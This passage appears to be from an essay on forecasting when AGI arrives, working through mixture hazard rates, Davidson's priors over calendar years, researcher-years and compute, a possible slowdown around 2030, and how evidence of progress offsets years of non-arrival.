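Gwern, who transcribed the chapter for his website, suggests applying it to AI forecasts, with each year as another drawer. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving within a hundred years, with every year equally likely. The chance of arrival in the next year starts at 0.8%. After seventy years without AGI, it has risen to 1.8%, while the chance of arrival by 2056 has fallen from 80% to 55%.

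This forecaster comes to think AGI is more likely to arrive next year only because of the deadline. If AGI arrives within the hundred years, and seventy have passed, it must arrive in one of the remaining thirty. Someone with no deadline in mind doesn't have this reason to raise their estimate for next year.

Gwern's notes also quote *Intelligence Explosion*, a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon that his analysis loosely inspired. Their model has no deadline. Each year, the toss of a coin of unknown bias decides whether AI arrives. The number of tosses isn't limited, so a failure doesn't make the next toss more likely to succeed and can only lower the estimated yearly chance.

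Falk and colleagues describe the same contrast with an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and may open them again. If the letter is in the desk, each look has a one in eight chance of finding it. After seven failures, the chance that the next look succeeds has fallen from 10% to 7.6%. But the chance that the letter is in the desk is still 61%, compared with 33% for a careful searcher, because she has probably missed some drawers.

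AI research seems to fall somewhere between the two. Researchers remember what they have tried, so a failed year can rule out some approaches. But nobody has a complete list of the possible approaches, so failures can't narrow the search to one remaining approach that must work.

Davidson considers one model with a probable upper limit, in which progress is measured by the computation used to develop an AI system. AGI is assumed to need at least as much computation as running a human brain for two weeks, and probably no more than the whole of evolution used. These amounts are about twenty factors of ten apart. Each factor of ten gets a 4% chance of being the one that produces AGI, which leaves a 20% chance that AGI needs more than evolution used. As in the desk problem, here with twenty drawers, the chance for the next factor of ten rises if the earlier ones have failed, from 4% at the first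 to 17% at the last. Davidson recommends this kind of model to people who are confident of an upper limit.

### Growth in the rates against disagreement between them

The identity behind Proschan's theorem covers both the rising and the falling cases. Let each component have its own rate $\lambda_i(t)$, which may change with time. The weights still shift as they do with constant rates, so differentiating $h = \sum_i w_i\lambda_i$ gives the average growth in the rates minus the same variance as before:

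$$\frac{dh}{dt} = E[\lambda_i'(t)] - \mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i(t))$$

with both the average and the variance taken over the current weights. The yearly chance rises while the average growth in the rates is larger than the variance between them, and falls while it is smaller.

In *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, Vaupel and Zhang prove the same identity for populations, where the variance measures how a group's make-up changes as its most vulnerable members die or leave.

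Suppose there are only two components, one with rate $\lambda(t)$ and weight $w$, and never with weight $1-w$. The average growth is then $w\lambda'$ and the variance is $w(1-w)\lambda^2$, so the yearly chance rises as long as

$$1-w < \frac{\lambda'}{\lambda^2}$$

For the short-term chance to keep rising, the weight on never must stay below the rate's growth divided by the rate's square. For a desk that takes $n$ units of time to search, the rate of finding the letter after time $t$, if it is there, is $1/(n-t)$. The growth of this rate equals its square, so the threshold is 1. The weight on "not in the desk" stays below 1 until the search ends, so the short-term chance rises throughout the search.

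### A rising rate combined with never

Most ways of thinking about AGI set no date by which it must arrive, but many give it a rate of arrival that rises over time, for instance because researchers build on earlier work or use more computing power each year. Suppose a forecaster puts 80% on a hypothesis in which the rate is $0.002t$, where $t$ is the number of years since 1956, and 20% on AGI never arriving. Under the first hypothesis, the rate is zero in 1956 and 2% a year ten years later, and the probability that AGI has not arrived after $t$ years is $e^{-0.001t^2}$. The last two columns of the table are in percentage points a year.

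| Years without AGI | Weight on the rising component | Its rate | Yearly chance | Average growth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10 | 78% | 2% | 1.6% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 73% | 4% | 2.9% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 62% | 6% | 3.7% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 45% | 8% | 3.6% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 10% | 12% | 1.2% | 0.02 | 0.13 |
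| 70 | 3% | 14% | 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

At first the two components make nearly the same predictions, because the rising component's rate is also near zero. The forecaster therefore learns very little from early failures, and the yearly chance rises almost as fast as the rising component's rate. The yearly chance peaks at 3.8% around year 34, when the variance begins to exceed the average growth. By year 60 it has fallen to 1.2%, even though, if AGI is possible, its chance of arriving in the coming year is higher than ever.

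Someone who let the rate grow but forgot to update the weights would calculate a yearly chance of 9.6% (80% of 12%) at year 60. The same mistake would make little difference at year 10. In *On mixture failure rates ordering*, Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005) prove that if the components always keep the same order from fast to slow, the true mixture rate is always below the average with fixed weights. They also give conditions under which the gap keeps widening.

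The date of the peak depends heavily on how fast the rate grows. If it grew a tenth as fast, at $0.0002t$, the yearly chance would peak at about 1.2% after 107 years. At year 70 it would be 1.0% and still rising, whereas under the original rate it is falling steeply by then. Both forecasts start with 20% on never and take account of the same seventy years without AGI. They differ because the median time to AGI, if it is possible, is about 26 years under the original rate and about 83 under the slower-growing one.

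If the weight on the never-arrives hypothesis is 5% instead of 20%, with the original growth rate, the yearly chance peaks later but still starts to fall after about 44 years, from a high of 6.4%. With no weight on that hypothesis, the yearly chance would keep rising with the component's rate forever.

### When every component is rising

Since never has a rate of zero at all times, one might suspect that the fall depends on including a hypothesis that makes no progress. It doesn't. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, show that a mixture can have a falling rate even if the rate of every component in it is rising. For two components, the mixture's rate falls exactly when

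$$w_1\lambda_1' + w_2\lambda_2' \le w_1 w_2(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2$$

This is the identity again, because the right-hand side is the variance of a quantity that takes one of two values.

Most of their numerical examples combine machine parts that wear out with a smaller number that fail at a constant low rate. In one, 95% of the parts have a failure rate that grows with the square of their age. The failure rate for the whole batch rises until only about a tenth of these parts still work, then falls. In another, 70% of the parts wear out more gradually, and the combined rate starts to fall when half of them still work.

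The combined failure rate can fall even when one group's rate grows exponentially. In a third example, 95% of the parts start with a failure rate of 20 per unit of time, which then grows exponentially, while the other 5% stay at 1. The combined rate starts to fall almost immediately, when about 90% of the first group is still working, because the two rates are so far apart from the start that their variance soon outweighs the growth.

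Gurland and Sethuraman found an exception, an artificial component whose rate rises only in short, increasingly steep bursts. When they mixed it with a constant-rate component, the mixture's rate never settled into a steady fall. Similarly, a forecaster who expected occasional breakthroughs to raise the chance of AGI might see the yearly chance jump after each breakthrough and then fall gradually until the next.

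The paper warns engineers that if they pool data from machines that are all wearing out, they may wrongly conclude that the machines improve with age. Likewise, the yearly chance of AGI can fall even if the forecaster is sure that, on every hypothesis, researchers get closer to AGI each year.

The result also changes when belief about difficulty is spread continuously. Finkelstein and Esaulova consider components that share a common pattern of growth, $\lambda(t)$, but multiply it by different constants. If those constants follow a gamma distribution, the mixture's rate is

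$$h(t) = \frac{\alpha\,\lambda(t)}{\beta+\Lambda(t)}$$

where $\Lambda(t)$ is the total of $\lambda$ up to time $t$. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, this is the Lomax formula $\alpha/(\beta+t)$. With $\lambda(t)=t$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=500$, the average rate before any updating is $0.002t$, close to the earlier example. The yearly chance now peaks at 3.2% after 32 years and is still 2.4% after seventy, compared with 0.4% for the forecaster who put 20% on never. The decline is gentler because hypotheses with slow but rising rates take over from the fast ones, and their rates have had seventy years to grow.

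If the shared pattern is exponential growth, the yearly chance need not fall. Finkelstein and Esaulova apply the formula to human mortality. Each person's risk of death rises exponentially with age, but the death rate among the very old levels off because the frailest people have already died. With $\alpha=1$ and rates that grow by 5% a year, a forecaster who started below a 5% yearly chance of AGI would see it rise towards 5% and level off. Giving any weight to the never-arrives hypothesis would eventually bring the yearly chance down.

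### AGI as several achievements

A component's rate can also rise because AGI requires several things and researchers can't have finished them all in the first year. In Davidson's simple model, AGI was more likely to arrive in 1956 than in any later year, which he considers unrealistic. One remedy is to start the model later, perhaps in 1966, but then the chance jumps from zero to its highest value at once. He prefers to treat AGI as a conjunction of separate achievements that must all be in place. These might be capabilities, such as automating teaching and automating driving, or breakthroughs that AGI depends on.

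Davidson treats the achievements as independent and gives each its own beta prior with one virtual success. He sets each achievement's first-trial probability so that AGI has about a 25% chance of arriving in the first hundred years, however many achievements it needs. The first-trial probability is 1/300 if AGI needs one achievement, 1/100 if it needs two, and 1/17 if it needs ten.

For two achievements, the probability that researchers have completed a given one after $t$ years is $t/(u+t)$, with $u=99$. Squaring this gives the probability that they have completed both, and the yearly chance of AGI is approximately

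$$h(t) \approx \frac{2t}{(u+t)(u+2t)}$$

In the first year the chance is only 0.01%, compared with 0.33% in the simple model. It peaks at 0.35% after 70 years ($u/\sqrt{2}$), when the simple model gives 0.27%, and then declines slowly.

The identity explains why the yearly chance rises before it falls. If the forecaster knew how hard each achievement was, the yearly chance of completing the set would start near zero and climb towards a limit, as it became likely that only one achievement was left. But the forecaster doesn't know, and each year of failure shifts belief towards the harder possibilities. This shift lowers the yearly chance, and eventually it outweighs the climb.

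Davidson also tried a sequential model, in which researchers must complete each step before they can start the next. The yearly chance stays low for longer than in the simple model and is higher afterwards. With ten steps, it overtakes the simple model's yearly chance after about fifty years.

After a few decades, all these models give similar answers. The yearly chance comes within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 35 years in the conjunctive models and about 50 years in the sequential ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the simple model, the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, is 4.2% for one achievement, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. The chance rises with the number of achievements because the total chance over the first hundred years is held fixed, so a lower chance in the early decades means a higher chance in later ones.

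If Davidson fixed the chance over five hundred years instead of a hundred, the yearly chance would stay low for longer, and requiring many achievements could lower the forecast for 2036. A sceptic could use the longer period to argue that a century of work had almost no chance of success. Davidson thinks it unreasonable to be confident of this, but gives the view some weight.

The agreement between the models also depends on the forecaster not knowing how many achievements remain. In the two-achievement model, someone who knew in 2020 only that AGI had not arrived would put 56% on one achievement being left and 44% on both. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 8.9% if one was left and 0.8% if both were. The 5.4% is a weighted average of these two forecasts, so reliable information about how many achievements remain could move it substantially in either direction.

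Davidson gives a more extreme version in an appendix. He assumes that work on every achievement began in 1956 and gives each a first-trial probability of 1/2, as Laplace's rule does. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement is known to remain in 2020, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three remain. The chance by 2120 falls proportionally much less, from 61% with one remaining to 22% with three.

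These figures would be the same if AGI had originally needed a thousand achievements and researchers had completed 997 of them. Almost anyone would take that record as a sign that the last three were probably manageable too. The record doesn't affect the model's forecast, because the model treats the difficulty of each achievement as unrelated to the others. Davidson uses the example to show how strong this assumption is. If the achievements tend to be hard or easy together, having three left would lower the forecast by much less.

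## Measuring the wait in years, researchers or compute

A forecaster who counts one trial per calendar year gives 1957 and 2026 equal weight as attempts at AGI, even though the field was far smaller in 1957. If ten people worked on AI in 1956, their number had to grow by about 13% a year to reach the 22,400 researchers who published in 2019. At that rate, half of all the research ever done was done in the latest six years.

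Davidson therefore repeats his calculation with two other measures of effort, researcher-years and compute (the computation that developers use to build AI systems). His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute.

To use such a measure, write $E(t)$ for the total effort up to time $t$, and $q$ for the chance of success per unit of effort, given failure so far. The yearly chance is then

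$$h(t) = q \times \frac{dE}{dt}$$

Failure lowers $q$, just as it lowered the yearly chance when every year counted the same. But the yearly chance can still rise if people put in more effort each year, and can drop suddenly if they put in less.

### Why percentages

The most obvious unit of effort, one researcher working for one year, gives strange forecasts for a growing field. If the forecaster starts with a beta prior with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of $1/N$, then after $R$ researcher-years without AGI, the chance that the next one produces AGI is $1/(N+R)$. A field growing at a rate $g$ will carry out about $gR$ researcher-years in the coming year, so the yearly chance is roughly $gR/(N+R)$. This starts near zero, climbs as $R$ approaches $N$, and then stays close to $g$ for as long as the growth lasts. With 11% growth, the forecaster would eventually give AGI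 about a 10% chance every year, even after a thousand years of failure.

Davidson rejects this measure for that reason, and because it concentrates the probability of arrival in a few decades. Someone very unsure how hard AGI is has no grounds to think success is much more likely after fifty years of work than after thirty or seventy. Davidson instead counts a trial each time the total number of researcher-years rises by 1%.

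He supports this choice with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If $A$ is the level of technology and $L$ the number of researchers, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\phi}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant and $\phi$ describes how earlier progress affects later research. A positive $\phi$ means that past discoveries make researchers more productive, and a negative one means that ideas get harder to find. Through the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate, which suggests that $\phi$ is below 1. Dividing both sides by $A^{\phi}$ and integrating over time gives

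$$A = \left[(1-\phi)\,\delta R\right]^{1/(1-\phi)}$$

A 1% rise in total researcher-years therefore always improves technology by the same percentage. With $\phi = 0.5$, for example, the improvement is 2.01%, whether the field is young or old. If every 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then every 1% rise in researcher-years also has a constant, unknown chance of producing it.

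That last "if" is a judgement that the economics doesn't settle. Someone could instead hold that equal absolute improvements have equal chances. Davidson finds this unappealing because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress, and because his uncertainty about the effort required spans several powers of ten. He also admits a weakness in all the measures he considered, which is that none of them treats a field's rapid growth in researchers as evidence of good progress, though it probably is.

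### More failures behind, more attempts ahead

Under the percentage rule, a field growing at a constant rate produces the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field produces more. Davidson bases the growth rate of a typical research field on the effective number of researchers in the United States, which grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. He chooses the first-trial probability so that an AI field growing at this rate would get the same forecast as when each trial is a calendar year.

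The number of peer-reviewed AI papers has actually grown by about 11% a year. Each calendar year of AI research therefore contains as many 1% increases as about two and a half years in a typical field. Call a year in the typical field an ordinary year, and let $k$ be the number of ordinary years in each calendar year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per ordinary year and one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is approximately

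$$\frac{16k}{299 + 64k + 16k}$$

The 64 calendar years of failure up to 2020 become $64k$ ordinary years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 become $16k$. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with $k = 1$ and 8% with $k = 2.5$. Applying $k = 2.5$ only to the future years would give 10%. The 8% figure is lower because it also counts more past failures, which partly offset the extra future attempts.

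As $k$ increases, the formula approaches 16/80, or 20%, but never exceeds it. That limit is the forecast from Laplace's rule, because enough failures outweigh any starting estimate. Faster growth raises sceptics' forecasts by the largest proportion. With 11% growth, the forecast rises from 1.5% to 3.3% for someone who started at 1/1000 per ordinary year, but only from 12% to 16% for someone who started at 1/50.

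Estimates of growth in the number of AI researchers range from 3% to 21% a year. With a starting value of 1/300, these give probabilities of AGI of 3.2% and 11%. Some individual research fields have grown by 8.6% a year. If that is the typical rate, AI's growth looks less unusual and the central estimate of that probability falls from 8% to 5.1%.

### Counting compute

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson starts from the compute one dollar would buy in 1956, so the first trial was the step from $1 to $1.01. That starting amount is arbitrary, but according to the notes Open Philanthropy published with the report, starting at $10 or $100 would raise the forecast for 2036 by only one or two percentage points.

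To convert compute into research, he uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on the ImageNet photographs by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to five doublings of compute. This makes a tenfold rise in compute equivalent to about eleven ordinary years.

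The table converts each measure into ordinary years. The last column gives Davidson's own figures, which the simple formula matches to within a percentage point.

| Measure of effort | Ordinary years, 1956–2020 | Ordinary years, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 159 | 40 | 7.9% |
| Compute, if the largest run costs $100 million by 2036 | 193 | 37 | 7.0% |
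| Compute, if the largest run costs $100 billion by 2036 | 193 | 69 | 13% |

The two compute rows share the same past and differ only in future spending, which nearly doubles the forecast.

Developers have increased training compute much faster than the lower assumption implied. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million and used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A $100 million run on hardware a hundred times cheaper, which Davidson called conservative for 2036, would use about $6 \times 10^{26}$. But training compute for leading models was still growing more than fourfold a year in 2025, and fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 reaches that amount around the start of 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has projected training runs costing about $10 billion, whereas Davidson assumed $1 billion for 2036 in his overall central estimate.

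An isolated forecaster who learned of this growth should lower the chance of AGI per ordinary year but raise it per calendar year. At fourfold growth, the six years after 2020 count as about 39 ordinary years of failure. They lower the chance per ordinary year by only 7%, because 193 such years had already gone by. But each new calendar year counts as 6.6 ordinary ones, so the chance per calendar year is about 1.2%, compared with 0.27% for someone who counts calendar years.

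The choice of measure is partly a matter of judgement, but the failure to develop AGI so far is also some evidence about which to trust. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to calendar years and to a version of the compute measure in which a doubling of compute matters as much as a doubling of research. That version gave AGI a higher chance of arriving early, so by 2020 its weight has fallen from 50% to 23%. The combined forecast for 2036 is then 8.3%, compared with 13% if the weights had stayed equal.

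### Late starting dates

Past years without AGI are weaker evidence if serious attempts began recently. One argument for starting the count in 2000 is that AGI was hardly possible on computers much weaker than a brain. Joseph Carlsmith, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that matching the brain takes about $10^{15}$ operations a second. According to the notes from Open Philanthropy, $1 billion could first buy a machine that fast around 2000.

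Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 reduces the years of failure from 64 to 20. This made only a modest difference with calendar years, but the later start excludes more failure under measures that grow faster. The central researcher-year estimate rises from 8% to 10%, and the high-end estimate, which assumes 16% growth and a first-trial probability of 1/100, rises from 15% to 25%.

Two of Davidson's compute models show the effect even more clearly. They draw on biological anchors, which are estimates of how much compute AGI might need, based on the natural processes that produced intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, developed this approach in a 2020 draft report that estimated when people could afford to train a transformative AI system.

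The first model gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses about $10^{24}$ operations, the computation in a human brain from birth to age thirty. It counts trials from 1956. The second gives AGI an even chance by about $10^{41}$ operations, Cotra's estimate for all the nervous systems in the course of animal evolution. It starts counting only at $10^{21}$ operations, the amount needed to run a brain-sized program for two weeks while developers fix its faults.

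AGI is likely to need vastly more compute under the evolution model than under the lifetime model, yet the evolution model gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036, at 13% with low spending and 22% with high spending, compared with 8.9% and 16%. By 2020, compute had nearly reached the level at which the lifetime model gives a 50% chance of AGI, so the failure to build it by then counted heavily against early success. In the evolution model, compute had gone through fewer than three of twenty tenfold increases. A forecaster who began with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible would have raised it to 38% by 2020 under the lifetime model, but only to 22% under the evolution model.

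A late start is reasonable if there were good grounds for expecting failure before it. But it also gives an optimist a convenient way to dismiss disappointing evidence, and the forecasts that combine optimism with a late start are the highest in the report, at a 28% chance of AGI by 2036 when trials are measured in compute. A late start protects a forecast less as compute grows, because failures after the start still count. By $10^{27}$ operations, which fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would reach in 2026, the evolution model includes six failed tenfold increases in compute, and its chance of success on the next has fallen from 4.8% to 3.7%.

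### Ruling out amounts of compute

Under these beta priors, failure makes every optimistic hypothesis less likely but never rules one out. A hypothesis that names a sufficient amount of compute, however, can be refuted. If someone claims that $10^{24}$ operations are enough to build AGI with the methods of the early 2020s, a larger training run with those methods that does not produce AGI refutes the claim. GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, twenty times as many, and was not AGI, so the weight on that hypothesis should go to zero, however confident its supporters were.

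The words "with the methods of the early 2020s" are essential. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, a child's brain becomes generally intelligent on roughly that much computation, so some way of learning must be efficient enough. Failure at $10^{25}$ operations shows only that nobody has found it. Because algorithms keep improving, an amount that was too small in 2022 could be enough in 2030. A forecaster who wants to rule out amounts of computation should therefore adjust them for better methods, or accept that some may have to be reconsidered.

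Davidson's log-uniform model initially gives each of twenty tenfold steps in compute the same 4% chance of producing AGI. He counts 2.7 of these steps as ruled out by 2020. Sharing their probability among the remaining possibilities raises the chance per step to about 4.5%. By 2036, low spending would cover another 3.3 steps, for a 15% chance of AGI, and high spending would cover another 6.3, for about 28%.

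By $10^{27}$ operations, the log-uniform forecaster's chance for the next tenfold step has risen to 5.3%. The evolution model covers the same range, but its chance has fallen to 3.7%. The same failures move the two estimates in opposite directions because the log-uniform forecaster is fairly confident of an upper limit, and a beta prior has too long a tail to represent that confidence.

The result therefore depends on whether the upper limit deserves that confidence. Even with enough compute to repeat all the computation of evolution, researchers would also need to know what environment to simulate and what to select for. Davidson gives equal weight to the log-uniform model, the two anchor models and the model based on research effort. This average gives his 15% for compute, and half of it comes from models that start late.

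### Will the yearly chance fall around 2030?

Some forecasters argue that the next few years are unusually likely to bring AGI, and that if they don't, the yearly chance will drop. The compute used for AI and the number of people working to improve AI have both been growing at rates that can't last. Once training runs cost $10 billion, a tenfold increase would cost about as much as the largest technology companies earn in a year, and another would bring the cost to around a trillion dollars. Electricity and chip production also limit growth. A workforce that doubles every year or two will soon run out of capable researchers to hire.

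Suppose each doubling of compute has a 1% chance of producing AGI. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles 2.3 times, so the yearly chance is about 2.3%. If growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, compute doubles only 0.49 times, and the yearly chance falls nearly fivefold, to 0.49%, even though neither the difficulty of AGI nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

In Davidson's long-range estimates, the yearly chance of AGI falls as growth in spending and researchers slows. He assumes that after 2036 spending on the largest training run stops rising and the number of researchers grows by only about 4% a year. His central estimates of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100 imply an average yearly chance of about 0.5% up to 2036 and 0.2% from then to 2100, though some of that fall comes from updating on the years without AGI.

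If growth stops, AGI may take an extremely long time. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/300 per ordinary year, and the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then stays constant. The chance of waiting more than 10,000 years is then 51%, compared with 3% when trials are calendar years. A forecaster with that view assigns no probability to "never", but for practical purposes is about evenly split on whether AGI will come.

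The drop would be more gradual measured in researcher-years than in compute. If the number of researchers stopped growing tomorrow, after growing by 11% a year, total researcher-years would still rise by about 11% in the first year and by 5% in the tenth. If training runs stopped getting larger, trials measured by compute would stop at once, because each one requires a training run larger than any before it.

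Better algorithms could partly offset the slowdown in compute. If they triple what each unit of compute can achieve every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year before the slowdown and 4.2-fold after it, and the yearly chance of AGI falls by a little under half. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test new ideas.

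The most important objection is that AI systems may take over much of AI research. Research labour would then no longer depend on how many people can be trained and hired, and could keep growing quickly through the 2030s. But these systems would run on the same scarce chips and electricity. The objection also holds only if systems that are good enough to replace researchers, but still short of AGI, arrive before growth slows. They might then prevent the slowdown, but if they were a few years late, the slowdown would hold back their own development.

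The chance per doubling may also not be constant. In the log-uniform model it rises as smaller amounts of compute prove insufficient, but not by enough for a full recovery. The chance per tenfold increase only triples from $10^{27}$ operations to the last step before $10^{41}$, and it would need to rise almost fivefold.

Counting in percentages is open to dispute. Someone who thinks each researcher-year or each large experiment is an equal attempt would expect a huge but constant effort to keep producing attempts at its peak rate. The sudden drop would disappear, leaving only the gradual decline from updating on failure.

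Even on the percentage view, slower growth only delays the doublings. The 2.3 doublings that take one year at the fast rate take almost five at the slow rate. I think there is a strong case that the yearly chance falls after growth slows, but the case for a fivefold drop in 2030 depends on compute mattering most, algorithmic progress slowing too, and the limits arriving on schedule.

### When failure changes the effort

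The amount of effort also depends on past results. After a long run of failures, funders may give up or carry on with less money. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) analyzes when a rational researcher should stop looking for something that may not exist.

Their researcher faces a continuous range of possible projects, ordered by cost, which rises without limit. The innovation is feasible with some probability. If it is feasible, exactly one project leads to it, and each project is equally likely to be that one. In every period the researcher chooses which projects to try. As in the desk problem, each failure lowers the probability that the innovation is feasible but raises the probability that any given untried project will succeed.

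The researcher never gives up, because each round of failures makes the untried projects look more promising. In each period the researcher tries every project worth its cost, up to one that only just breaks even. If they all fail, the projects just beyond that break-even point become worth trying. Some projects always remain, because trying them all at once would be too expensive. If the innovation is not feasible, the search therefore goes on forever, at an intensity that shrinks towards zero.

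A simplified example shows how this affects the chance of success. Suppose the innovation has an 80% chance of being feasible and is worth 5 units. The project at position $j$, between 0 and 1, costs $1/(1-j)$, and the researcher looks only one period ahead.

| Period | Share of projects tried | Chance of success per 1% of projects | Chance of success in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.8% | 60% |
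| 2 | 15% | 2.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 3.1% | 1.9% |

The chance of success per project almost quadruples, but the chance per period falls by 97% because the researcher tries so few projects by the end. Someone who knew only how many periods had passed would learn much less from a failure in the fourth period than from one in the first.

Benkert and Letina contrast this with standard "bandit" models, in which a researcher keeps investing in one project of unknown quality. In those models, failure only makes the researcher more pessimistic, and the researcher quits after a finite time. They warn outsiders against ending a long search too readily, since persistence that looks stubborn may be a sensible response to past failures. AGI could fit either model, depending on whether failed approaches make the untried ones look better or make the whole goal look worse.

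In one respect it fits neither, because effort has risen steeply during the wait. AI developers sell useful products along the way, and investors respond to those products as well as to how far off AGI is. Davidson notes that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier, cheaper runs give promising results. High spending is therefore more likely in worlds where AGI is within reach.

This link between difficulty and investment raises the forecast. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy, with a 2% chance of arriving per doubling of compute, or hard, with a 0.5% chance. Investors fund two doublings a year if it is easy and half a doubling if it is hard. The yearly chance is then 4% if AGI is easy and 0.25% if it is hard, for an average of 2.1%. A forecaster who multiplied the average chance per doubling by the average number of doublings would get only 1.6%.

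## Weighing non-arrival against evidence of progress

People who follow AI in 2026 know more than Davidson's isolated forecaster. They know that AGI hasn't arrived, and they have also watched AI systems go from completing short programming exercises to completing some jobs that take a professional a full day. A year without AGI counts against the fast component, but impressive progress during that year may count in its favour.

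To combine the two, multiply each component's weight by two factors, then rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i \times P(\text{no arrival} \mid i) \times P(\text{observed progress} \mid \text{no arrival}, i)$$

A forecaster who uses only the non-arrival factor is in effect assuming that the observed progress was equally likely under every component.

Suppose AGI arrives at a rate of 25% a year under the fast hypothesis and 2% a year under the slow one. A year without AGI multiplies the odds of fast against slow by $e^{-0.25}/e^{-0.02}$, or about 0.79. If the progress seen that year was twice as likely under the fast hypothesis, the combined factor is 0.79 × 2, or about 1.6, so the forecaster should put more weight on fast arrival even though AGI did not arrive. If the progress was only half as likely under the fast hypothesis, the odds fall to about 0.40 times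 their earlier value.

The table shows how the estimates change for a forecaster who starts with 20% on fast arrival and 80% on slow arrival, and therefore with a 6.6% yearly chance of AGI.

| Probability of the progress under fast, relative to slow | Odds of fast against slow multiply by | New weight on fast | New yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 0.40 | 9% | 4.1% |
| Equally likely | 0.79 | 17% | 5.8% |
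| 1.26 times as likely | 1.00 | 20% | 6.6% |
| Twice as likely | 1.59 | 28% | 8.5% |

Progress therefore has to be only 1.26 times as likely under the fast-arrival hypothesis to cancel a year of non-arrival. With the earlier example's rates of 10% and 1%, 1.09 times is enough, but cancelling seventy years of non-arrival would require progress to be about 540 times as likely. Because non-arrival is strong evidence only over several decades, what people learn about AI systems in a single year can easily change their forecasts more than that year's non-arrival does.

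The progress factor is conditional on no arrival, which matters most for the fast component. Suppose that, if AGI is easy, 60% of years bring large advances and 40% bring small ones, and that AGI arrives in 35% of the years with large advances and 10% of the years with small ones. AGI then arrives in 25% of years overall. Only 52% of the years without arrival bring large advances, because AGI is more likely to arrive in years with large advances. A forecaster who used 60% would give the fast component too much weight after a year of large advances without AGI.

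### Good progress that still disappoints

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revised his AI forecast in 2025 after OpenAI released GPT-5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the probability that AI systems will be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 at about 15%, down from 25%. He also described such automation within three years as roughly half as likely as he had thought.

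Greenblatt's main evidence came from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a human professional would need. He reported that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought that companies might make even faster progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, in which case horizons might already have reached eight hours.

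The same results could be above the historical trend and still count against the fast hypothesis. They also counted against the view that progress was about to level off. Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%, so his probability for the four years from 2029 through 2032 rose from 25% to 30%.

The roughly eight months that had passed since his earlier forecast explain little of the change. If he had spread the original 25% over four years at a constant rate, eight months without automation would have lowered it to about 21%. He presumably thought automation less likely in 2025 than in 2028, so the reduction would be even smaller.

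In April 2026 Greenblatt moved the other way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives perhaps a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, defined as the point at which firing all the human researchers would slow the work by only about 5%. He gives a 30% chance to a weaker milestone, the point at which a company would lose less by firing those researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

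Moving from 15% to 26% doubles the odds, despite about eight more months without automation. Greenblatt had been surprised by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, and then by Opus 4.6. He had also seen AI systems complete very large programming tasks whose results they could easily check. He estimated that the time horizon on such tasks was about twenty times as long as on METR's tests, whereas he had previously expected it to be four times as long.

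He tested the systems on some large tasks himself. On two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years, the systems completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of work. On a hard AI research task whose starting point people had already optimised, the systems made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. They wasted computing time and were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. He reports that this judgement is improving considerably more slowly than the systems' general ability to carry out tasks, which limits how much the programming results should shorten his forecast.

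### A forecast that lengthened and then shortened

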